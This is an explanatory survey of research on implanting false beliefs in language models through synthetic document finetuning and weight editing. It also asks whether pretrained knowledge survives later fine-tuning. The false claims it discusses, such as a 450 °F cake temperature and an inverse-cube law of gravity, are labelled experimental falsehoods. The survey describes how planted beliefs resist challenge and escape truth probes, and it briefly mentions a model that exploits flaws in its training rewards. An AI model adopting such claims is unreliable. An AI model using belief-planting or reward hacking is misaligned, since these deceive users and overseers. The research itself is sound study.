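| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of recent events |
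| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Contradicts nothing in the training data |

The cake claim, which gives a wrong oven temperature, counts as egregious, but it is less absurd than some others in that group, such as the claim that honeybees can break the sound barrier.

They compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. AlphaEdit finds a layer involved in recalling a fact and directly alters a weight matrix there so that the internal pattern for a subject, such as cake baking, leads to a new object, such as 450 °F. To protect other knowledge, it restricts the change to directions that barely affect the network's activations on 20,000 Wikipedia passages.

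AlphaEdit suits facts that link one thing to another. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence claims, and many of those claims were still too complicated for it. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore don't show how well it would handle a simple change of temperature.

### Using a claim and defending it

Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues measured it by generality, robustness and internal representation.

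The researchers tested generality by looking for the false claim in answers to questions that didn't ask about it. They had the cake model write code for a smart oven, describe heat safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate how much a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones.

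Both prompting and SDF did well on these tests, but less well when practical tasks involved egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF could also change answers to questions far removed from the implanted claim. For example, a model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave the implanted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

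These results show that SDF does more than teach a model to recite a sentence. But they can't show that it replaces the old belief, because prompting also did well. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the prompted model must still have stored everything it knew before.

The researchers also tested whether models would keep the false claims when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim was true. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. Models that had only been prompted with the claims often abandoned them. Models trained with SDF usually kept them, except for some of the egregiously false ones.

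In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment to remove protections for abortion rights. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the amendment had passed 52% to 48%. When they asked a prompted model to find the error in a passage containing this claim, it replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. That figure was not in the passage, so the model had evidently recalled it from pretraining. The model trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) raised a confused objection about when a six-week abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

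Other kinds of pressure had little effect on claims taught through SDF. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted a claim, the models often kept both the claim and the facts, saying vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question didn't weaken the claims either. When a false answer would cause real harm, models told to pretend often stopped pretending. Models trained with SDF kept subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than those models did.

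The retrained models changed their answers substantially after reading the truth in what looked like web search results. Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, and for most categories, false search results swayed the original model about as much as true ones swayed the retrained model. Since authoritative text can override genuine knowledge too, the changed answers don't show that the retrained models still held the old belief. They may have been repeating what they had just read.

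### Hot cakes and inverse cubes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would restore the old beliefs. They implanted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They then asked it to think critically about its own knowledge and varied how long it thought. In some prompts they asked for up to 30 steps, and in others they asked it to imagine thinking for between five seconds and a full working day. They also set exact token limits.

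Longer reasoning made almost no difference, up to 1,200 tokens, when the model began to repeat itself. It changed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response about baking cakes, it said that 350 °F is common advice, compared that with 450 °F and chose 450 °F.

The model therefore still had access to the old figure, unless it had learned the remark about common advice from synthetic documents that mentioned 350 °F to correct it. But it now treated the figure as a common mistake rather than the right temperature. People who change their minds often remember what they used to think, and a model may likewise store an answer it no longer believes.

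Surviving this test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning their existing beliefs. If so, a model could reason at length from a false belief without ever checking it.

The claim about gravity gave a different result. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under Newton's inverse-square law, but to an eighth under the implanted inverse-cube law. The retrained Llama model used the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

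Wang and colleagues had seen the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It solved problems with the inverse-cube law but rejected the law when they showed it descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely to be true. The prompt included the true account, so Haiku only had to recognise it. Llama saw only the false account, so its answer is better evidence that the old knowledge had survived. However, because Llama was asked to find what was false, it could easily have guessed by picking the most suspicious statement.

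### What a truth probe can detect

A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most claims implanted by SDF as true and the facts they contradicted as false, except for the most egregious claims. But prompting produced a similar result, as this summary of the main tests shows.

| Method | Use in related tasks | Resistance to challenge | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
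| Prompting | Strong | Weak | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| AlphaEdit | Weak | Weak | Performs poorly |
| SDF | Strong, less so for egregious claims | Strong, less so for egregious claims | Mostly reads the claim as true |

A prompted model still has its old knowledge, so this probe can classify an old fact as false while the weights still store it. The test measures how the network represents a statement in one context, and the network may represent it differently in another.

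Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining fact, and repeated this for each fact. Because the training set included other implanted falsehoods, the probe could learn whatever they had in common. The implanted true facts stopped it from succeeding merely by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

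These probes caught most of the false claims. They missed all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the network represents these claims in a way that no such probe can separate from genuine knowledge. (The probes are linear, meaning that they add up weighted activations and compare the total with a threshold, so a more complicated method might still find a difference.)

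The claims about events after the cutoff are the least informative about whether a new belief replaces an old one, since the model had no earlier belief about those events. The claims listed as false in this category also include the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened. If Slocum and colleagues implanted that version, a probe that classified it as true was correct. The three claims about events before the cutoff are better evidence because they contradicted reports in the model's training data.

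A probe can detect a claim even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe relied on patterns associated with false statements and conspiracy theories, which might reflect disbelief. But it also relied on patterns for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may have relied on this difference, and a model can represent a claim as surprising while still believing it.

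### What makes an implanted belief deeper

Models usually began to adopt the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For egregious claims, adding more documents continued to increase adoption. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well for plausible claims but not for egregious ones. When the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of training steps, the share of open-ended answers that agreed with a false claim about code comments fell from 80% to 50%.

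Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of distinct prompts used to write them. At one extreme, they trained only on paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents led the model to use the claim much more widely when answering indirect questions, but made little difference to its answers to direct ones. They take this as evidence that variety forces the network to connect the claim with its other knowledge. However, varied documents also contain a wider range of contexts, so the model may simply have been trained to give the new answer in more of the contexts the researchers later tested.

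Agreement among the documents and direct statement of the claim did more than realism to make the model believe it. It made no clear difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none. A notice at the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the egregious claims. When asked, the original model could tell from the notice that the documents were false, but training on them still moved it towards the claim.

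An instruction to pretend had a much greater effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with a statement that the claims were false and an instruction to answer as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the models went back to giving true answers. The researchers suspect that training had changed how the models play a role but not how they ordinarily answer. Whatever the reason, a model can learn to give a false answer fluently in one context without giving it in another.

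The best predictor of how successfully a claim was implanted was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief, while the model's plausibility ratings predicted much less. Claims with low priors were therefore harder to implant, even though in the forum post discussed earlier, related statements with low priors moved the furthest.

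### Beliefs that stay close to the question

Later experiments have not always found the wide effects that Slocum and colleagues report. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 study, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but their behaviour on practical tasks and their answers to loosely related questions didn't change.

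The same study trained models on conversations with liberal or conservative opinions. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training data, but it still affected the models' results on a practical test of gender bias. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than facts implanted through documents.

The two kinds of training differed in subject as well as format, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations could implant facts about as well as documents, provided the model trained on the user's messages as well as the replies. The tests also differed in how much they depended on the new facts. A model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F needs that number to write an oven program, but a model that has learned new facts about factory farming could reasonably give the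 same advice as before.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that the training recipe can affect whether a model uses a belief it states. The researchers implanted beliefs about what different authorities reward in computer code. In early trials, the models stated the beliefs reliably when asked but often didn't use them while coding. To make the knowledge more available, the researchers then dropped the masked marker and the ordinary web text. They reasoned that the marker acts as a trigger, so the claim is partly suppressed wherever the marker is absent. The method that stops a model from mentioning cakes in unrelated contexts may therefore also stop it from using the belief when it is relevant.

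Implanted beliefs may also fail to serve their intended purpose. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that when a model learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards, SDF could not stop it from misbehaving more broadly.

### A belief that appears with a tag

SDF needs a separate training run for each set of claims. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put a tag containing the relevant fact before each document. They computed the loss only on the document, not on the tag. They also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, so that the trained model would behave as before when the tag was missing or irrelevant.

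They tested the method mainly on Qwen3-8B, with facts that had not appeared in training. A response counted towards the belief rate only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or prompt, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On facts from two public datasets, it was lower, at about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

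For most categories, the model used facts from the tag in indirect reasoning almost as often as models trained with SDF on one fact each, but it abandoned a fact more easily when a user disputed it. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, most of the apparent belief was obedience. The model acted on the facts in about 90% of responses, but responses that did so without mentioning the prompt made up at most 20% of the total.

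Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller model for acting on a fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate, but they acknowledge that the training may only have taught the model to leave out the source.

To get evidence that didn't depend on what the model wrote, the researchers translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's activations produced many of these terms when the tag contained a false fact. The retrained model's activations produced about as few as they did for true facts.

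Yet the model's weights still held the old answers. At the learning rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model rejected the false facts as often as the original did when the tag was absent. At two higher learning rates, it gave false answers even without the tag. In the successful version, the old and new answers clearly coexist, because the model gives one or the other depending on the context, and its activations show little sign of the conflict while it gives the new one.

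### Replacement or coexistence?

A simple model of coexistence treats the probability of an answer as a weighted average:

P(450 | prompt) = s × P_new(450) + (1 − s) × P_old(450)

Here P_new and P_old are the probabilities under the new and old accounts, and s is the weight that the prompt gives to the new one. Suppose "450" has a probability of 0.98 under the new account and 0.01 under the old. If a baking question sets s to 0.95, the model answers 450 about 93% of the time. If a request to look for errors sets s to 0.10, the same model, with its parameters unchanged, answers 450 about 11% of the time.

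If fine-tuning had replaced the old belief, no prompt could recover P_old. A single clear return of the old answer would therefore be strong evidence against replacement, while repeated failures to recover it would make replacement more likely but not prove it. A model that switches from "passed" to "defeated" when told it is wrong may be guessing. Recalling the 59% vote is stronger evidence, because the model could hardly have guessed that detail.

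By this standard, the model seems to have kept its old belief alongside the inverse-cube law. The cake claim is less clear, because the model mentions the old temperature but prefers the new one even after reflection. For subtle claims, and for claims about events before the cutoff, most challenges failed to restore the old answers. This is the best evidence that new beliefs replaced old ones, but a model that kept both and strongly preferred the new account would produce the same results. Even the models that kept repeating false information about hazardous subjects when users tried to bypass their safeguards may have held the correct information in a form that those prompts didn't bring out.

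The size of the weight change also doesn't show whether the old belief has gone. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, could implant strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents. An addition that small seems better suited to redirecting the network's answers than to erasing everything it had learned about a subject. But it might be enough to disrupt the few connections that one fact depends on.

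## Does older content resist because it came first or because there was more of it?

When researchers trained the cake model on 450 °F, the old figure of 350 °F had two advantages. The model had learned it first, and from a great many recipes, cookbooks and oven manuals. Most of what a model learns in pretraining has both advantages, so its survival through fine-tuning doesn't show which one matters. Some explanations depend on neither advantage.

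| Possible explanation | Why the old answer would last | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Early training shapes the network in ways that later training can't undo | Train on the same two sets of documents in both orders |
| Volume | More statements of a fact give it a higher starting probability | Vary how often facts appear, with all of them mixed together |
| Variety | Many contexts lead to the old answer, and the new documents cover only some of them | Vary the kinds of document but not the number |
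| Connected facts | Other things the model has stored imply the old answer | Teach invented facts with and without supporting facts |
| Small updates | Fine-tuning moves the weights too little, or LoRA moves them in too few directions | Compare updates of equal size and different rank |
| Lost plasticity | After long pretraining, a network learns anything new less well | Teach the same facts to early and late checkpoints |

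Several of these could be true at once.

### Training as compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that older content resists because there was more of it, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They use "elasticity" to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to keep, and return to, the distribution it learned in pretraining.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. The total for a document is its summed cross-entropy loss converted to bits, so a model with lower loss on a dataset compresses it better.

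Ji and colleagues then replace the network with an idealised compressor. It arranges all possible texts as a tree, in which every branch adds a token and has a weight equal to the share of the dataset that follows it. Larger models can store deeper trees. If the compressor has to handle several datasets at once, the weight of each branch is an average in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

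p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + …) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + …)

Here |D₁| is the size of the first dataset and p₁ is the branch's weight in it. This is frequency matching again, applied to whole texts.

The main theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for the pretraining text, D₂ is much smaller and stands for the fine-tuning data, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for some later disturbance. According to the theorem, as D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes about k times as fast as its compression of D₁, where k is |D₁| / |D₂|. Size multiplied by change is therefore roughly the same for both:

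|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Each Δ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. If there is a thousand times more pretraining text than fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour should change about a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and each stretches by that force divided by its stiffness. A force of 10 newtons stretches a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre by one centimetre, and a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by one metre. The size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, and the change in divergence corresponds to the stretch. But a stretched spring also pulls back when released. Nothing in the theorem corresponds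 to that, and a fine-tuned model stays as it is unless someone trains it further.

### A theorem without a training order

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets combined. The combination is the same whichever dataset came first, so the theorem can't show that coming first is an advantage.

Fine-tuning usually trains the model on the new documents alone. In the two-answer example, the model ended up preferring 450 no matter how strongly it had preferred 350 before. Training on the old and new documents together would have stopped at a mixture of the two answers.

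When training happens in sequence, earlier evidence affects the outcome only through the starting probability. If the starting probability in the two-answer example matches the share of pretraining statements that give 350, raising that share from 99% to 99.99% makes the ratio of old answers to new ones about a hundred times as large, but less than doubles the number of steps needed to overturn the old answer. Ten times as much pretraining text with the same proportions would make no difference in this example.

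The inverse relation between size and change also depends on the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes that the probabilities different datasets assign to the same text are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. A simpler case gives a different result. Suppose 10,000 documents give 350 and 100 give 450, and we add ten that give 400. The share of "350" falls from 0.9901 to 0.9891, and the share of "450" from 0.00990 to 0.00989. Both fall by about 0.1% of their earlier value, so the loss rises by about 0.001 on both original datasets, despite their different sizes.

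The theorem also has a problem with the direction of the change. It uses a normalised rate, which Ji and colleagues define as a constant minus the compression rate. By that definition, the normalised rate rises when compression improves, but they interpret a rise as a deterioration. The proof has the normalised rate rising for both D₁ and D₂, so the theorem taken literally implies that the disturbance improves compression of both. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

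### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues split the claim into two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, and rebound means that a fine-tuned model returns to it quickly.

To test resistance, researchers divided each of three fine-tuning datasets into thirds and saved a checkpoint after training on each third. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and sometimes large (0.2268 against 0.3229).

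One study concludes that it's easier to move a model back towards pretraining than away from it. But the study used different target texts for each direction, and some texts are easier to predict than others. If the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss even without any resistance.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They scored the models by how many of their own reviews a classifier rated positive. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off. The effect also appeared when the negative reviews came first. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more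 pretraining, up to three trillion tokens.

Ordinary training would produce a fast initial fall, because a model that almost never writes negative reviews takes larger steps towards them. This doesn't explain why the most positive models ended up lowest, because in the two-answer example a model with a stronger preference for the old answer stays behind throughout. Something else must have changed, but it need not be a pull towards the pretraining distribution, since training on negative reviews makes a model write more of them anyway. Training on text unrelated to films would be a fairer test, because the content of that text could not push the model back to its original mixture of reviews.

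Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions and compared examples that produced large gradients with examples that produced moderate ones. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both stayed closer to their pretrained versions after training on the large-gradient examples. The KL divergence was 0.14 for Qwen and 0.51 for Llama, compared with 0.18 and 0.68 after training on the moderate-gradient examples.

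These differences are consistent with elasticity, but they show only which model finished closer to the pretrained one. Without knowing how far each model was from the pretrained one before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether either moved back toward it. The examples with large gradients also tended to have short answers, whereas chat models give long ones. Training on these examples may have made the models' answers shorter, and so more like a pretrained model's in style.

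### Twenty facts, one after another

If coming first protects a fact, it should also protect the first facts a model learns during fine-tuning. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the main experiment, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model before starting on the next. They later tested whether the model could recall the facts and use them, for example by inferring that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

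Some models trained on the same statement of each fact over and over, in two formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After training on the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while those trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

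Varied examples might have helped the model store the earlier facts more securely, or they might have made the later training less destructive. To find out which, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training on the original fact independently of the training on the later ones. They repeated this for 24 original facts. The table shows the share of questions about the original fact that the models still answered correctly.

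| Training on the original fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using varied examples for the original fact had no clear effect on that accuracy (a change of −2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1).

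This result counts against two of the explanations. Every fact had a similar amount of training, and being learned earlier did not protect the older ones. Learning a fact from varied examples didn't protect it either, although it did make the fact easier to use at first. Straight after learning a fact by repetition, models often stated it without answering the question, so their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. But 24 examples are very few compared with the range of contexts in pretraining, so much greater variety might have a protective effect that this experiment couldn't detect.

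The size of the updates could account for much of the result. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the size of these changes. The adapters' low rank is a less likely explanation, since they report that retention also depended on the later data under full fine-tuning. A penalty that cut the overlap between adapters by more than half also had little effect, with accuracy at 46.7% compared with 44.4% without it.

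Some of the loss came from general damage to the model. After it was taught twenty invented facts with varied examples, its average score on a set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model had gained those abilities before it learned any of the invented facts.

The later facts may have made the earlier ones harder to retrieve without erasing them completely. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median case, the original statement kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a later fact. However, the log-probability of one statement is indirect evidence that the model retained the fact.

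### What later training does to edited facts

Researchers can also change a fact by editing the weights directly, as AlphaEdit does. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, made between 100 and 10,000 edits in each of several models, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. They tested 254 combinations of model, data and method.

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the success rate fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA training and to 24% after full fine-tuning. In GPT2-XL with 100 edits, it fell from 97% to 18%. Cheng and colleagues call the drop from 93% to 50% the largest, but the other two are larger.

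On average, full fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate by 38%, while LoRA and a related low-rank method reduced it by 29 to 30%. This would be expected if larger updates do more damage. But in GPT-J the order was reversed, and full fine-tuning often left the edits almost untouched.

Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 edits in Llama 2 and then fine-tuned only the layers that contained them. The success rate for the edits fell from 100% to 57.8%, while the rate for neighbouring pretrained facts, which the edits were not supposed to change, rose from 72.4% to 79.5%. The pretrained facts clearly did better, though some of their rise may be a recovery from damage that the edits had done. They were both older and more common than the edits, and had entered the network by a different method, so the result can't separate the effect of order from that of volume.

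Elasticity implies that a model that loses an edit should return to its original answer. Models sometimes did, but in other cases they gave a third answer. For example, one model originally said that the artist Laurent Cars had worked in "Paris". An edit changed this to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Cheng and colleagues suggest from such examples that models often fall back on a common word of the right kind. The edits that survived also tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while those that disappeared had rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. The pattern is only suggestive because they examined these examples by hand, but it has more to do with how common a word is than with which answer came first.

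### Does long pretraining make a network harder to change?

A network's plasticity is its ability to learn something new. If plasticity declines during pretraining, the network might fail to learn new facts because they come late in training, no matter how strongly it learned the old ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for the cause in the feed-forward layers, which do much of the work of storing facts. Each of these layers computes

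FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the hidden state and f is a nonlinear function. Each row of V is a memory vector, and f(xKᵀ) determines how much each one contributes to the output. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of these contributions over many tokens and converted them into shares c₁, c₂ and so on that add up to one. The knowledge entropy of a layer is then

H = −Σ cᵢ log cᵢ

and the figure for the whole network is the sum over its layers. If a layer with four memory vectors uses them equally, H is 1.39. If one vector supplies 85% of the total and the others 5% each, H is 0.59.

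In the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining. Kim and colleagues then trained checkpoints from different stages on medical abstracts, with 130 passages about fictional subjects mixed in ten times each. Later checkpoints learned less about the fictional subjects and, judging by six general benchmarks, forgot more of what they already knew. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

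Anything that rises or falls steadily during pretraining would produce correlations this high, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Kim and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. When they boosted the less active half of the memory vectors in the final checkpoint, the model learned more and forgot less. It still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, so narrow use of memory can be only part of the cause.

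The increase in forgetting matters most here, because if late checkpoints were simply rigid, they would lose less as well as learn less. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, likewise found them fragile. They trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise damaged the model's predictions, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In OLMo-1B, a checkpoint pretrained on three trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower after instruction tuning than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers found no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter model, up to three trillion tokens.

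This sensitivity could also explain some of the rebound results. The TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining may have changed faster because the same training affects them more, not because they were pulled towards the original distribution. Lost plasticity could explain why a new fact fails to take hold, but it doesn't obviously explain why old facts would survive in a network that is easier to damage. The relationship between plasticity and forgetting may vary between networks, since *Local Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite in image networks, where those that stayed more adaptable overwrote earlier tasks more easily.

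How soon plasticity declines depends on a model's size. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each. At intervals, they took a copy and measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese. Every model first benefited from practice or showed no gain, and eventually became slower to learn. The decline began at about

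T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about nine trillion for one with seven billion, but both figures are far outside the range of the experiment. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all the languages were mixed together, so changes of language can't be the only cause. The researchers measured several internal changes, including inactive units and larger weights, but none of them tracked the decline in every model.

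Evidence from larger models is mixed. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models on web pages published after each model's original data ended, then asked them true-or-false questions about recent news. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points in OLMo2-7B, which had about 600 pretraining tokens per parameter, and fell by 1.1 points in Llama 3.2 1B, which had up to 9,000. Across the six models, those with more tokens per parameter tended to improve less (rank correlation −0.63, using a related score). Llama 3.1 8B was the main exception, improving less than its ratio would suggest.

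The models also differed in their architecture and training data, so the length of pretraining may not be responsible. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) shows that training settings matter too. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, can make a model easier to fine-tune even when it slightly raises the pretraining loss.

### Separating order from amount

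A direct test of order has to vary when a model sees some text while keeping the amount of that text the same. Harwani and Zheng (2026) came close to this in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They split the training of language models with 100 million to one billion parameters into two halves. The first half was either English or something else, such as German, Finnish or computer code, and the second was mostly English for every model. At all three model sizes, the models that began with something else finished with a higher loss on English, which Harwani and Zheng call primacy bias.

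But the models that began with English trained on it in both halves, so they saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng argue that each half was long enough for learning to largely level off. Even so, language models usually keep improving slowly with more text, so some of the difference may come from the extra English rather than from seeing English first.

In their experiments, small image networks first learned random labels for a set of pictures, then trained for much longer, mostly on correct labels for other pictures. The smaller networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, but this difference almost disappeared in the larger ones. Networks of every size had mostly lost the random labels they learned first. Early training can therefore make later learning harder even when the network forgets what it learned early on. A network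 can also encode the order of its training without favouring older material. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model's activations encode how recently it trained on something.

The evidence for volume is more direct. In Krishnan and colleagues' study, the smallest model better remembered the invented biographies that appeared more often. Order is unlikely to explain this, because all the biographies were part of one pretraining run.

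Repetition also continues after pretraining. Öncel and colleagues found that five of their six models got better at questions about events before their original cutoff. Between 60 and 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in an earlier crawl, so the models were often training on old pages again. Later training therefore keeps reinforcing widely known facts, but not facts from a single batch of synthetic documents.

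A large volume of text about a subject doesn't always make its facts harder to change. Mousavi and colleagues trained models on updated Wikipedia pages and found that the best predictor of whether a model ever learned an update was how often the person or place had appeared in pretraining. Models learned new facts about frequently mentioned people and places and then lost them again, but they learned almost nothing about rarely mentioned ones. Text that repeats the old answer strengthens it, but text that only mentions the subject may make a new answer easier to learn.

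Facts that receive equal amounts of training also differ in how long they last. In the 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues, seeing a false claim once every 1,200 batches was enough for a model to learn to predict it perfectly, and the claims that lasted longest were those that contradicted common knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a belief resists change because it is connected to other facts.

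## When a fine-tuned model stops recalling a fact, is the fact erased or only hidden?

Pretrained facts can seem hard to overwrite. Llama models usually needed thousands of synthetic documents before they began to adopt a false claim, and even then some of the old answers came back under questioning. Yet other models have lost facts within a few hundred steps of training on text that never mentioned those facts. Such unrelated training may remove only the model's access to the knowledge, which stays in the weights.

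Psychologists first reported such losses in much smaller networks. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a network trained to add one to single digits lost that ability as it learned to add two. Researchers now use "catastrophic forgetting" for any large loss of earlier abilities or knowledge caused by training on new data, whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. When it is only hidden, they call the loss spurious forgetting.

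### A collapse before any learning

*How do language models learn facts?* describes a collapse in recall under controlled conditions. The researchers trained a model with about 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a university and an employer. The text always gave the person's name and the type of attribute before its value, so the model could predict the value well only if it had learned about that person. The researchers then continued training the model on biographies of new people.

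Performance on the original people collapsed in roughly the first hundred steps, when the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Adding more new people made the drop worse. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped performance recover later but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

The researchers concluded that learning about new people corrupts the associations stored in the feed-forward layers, and they describe much of the old knowledge as erased. Further training on people the model had already seen, but only rarely, caused no such collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The collapse also didn't come from a change in where the model looks in the text, because its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on, barely changed. A tiny network without attention showed the same collapse after learning 8,192 arbitrary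 pairs.

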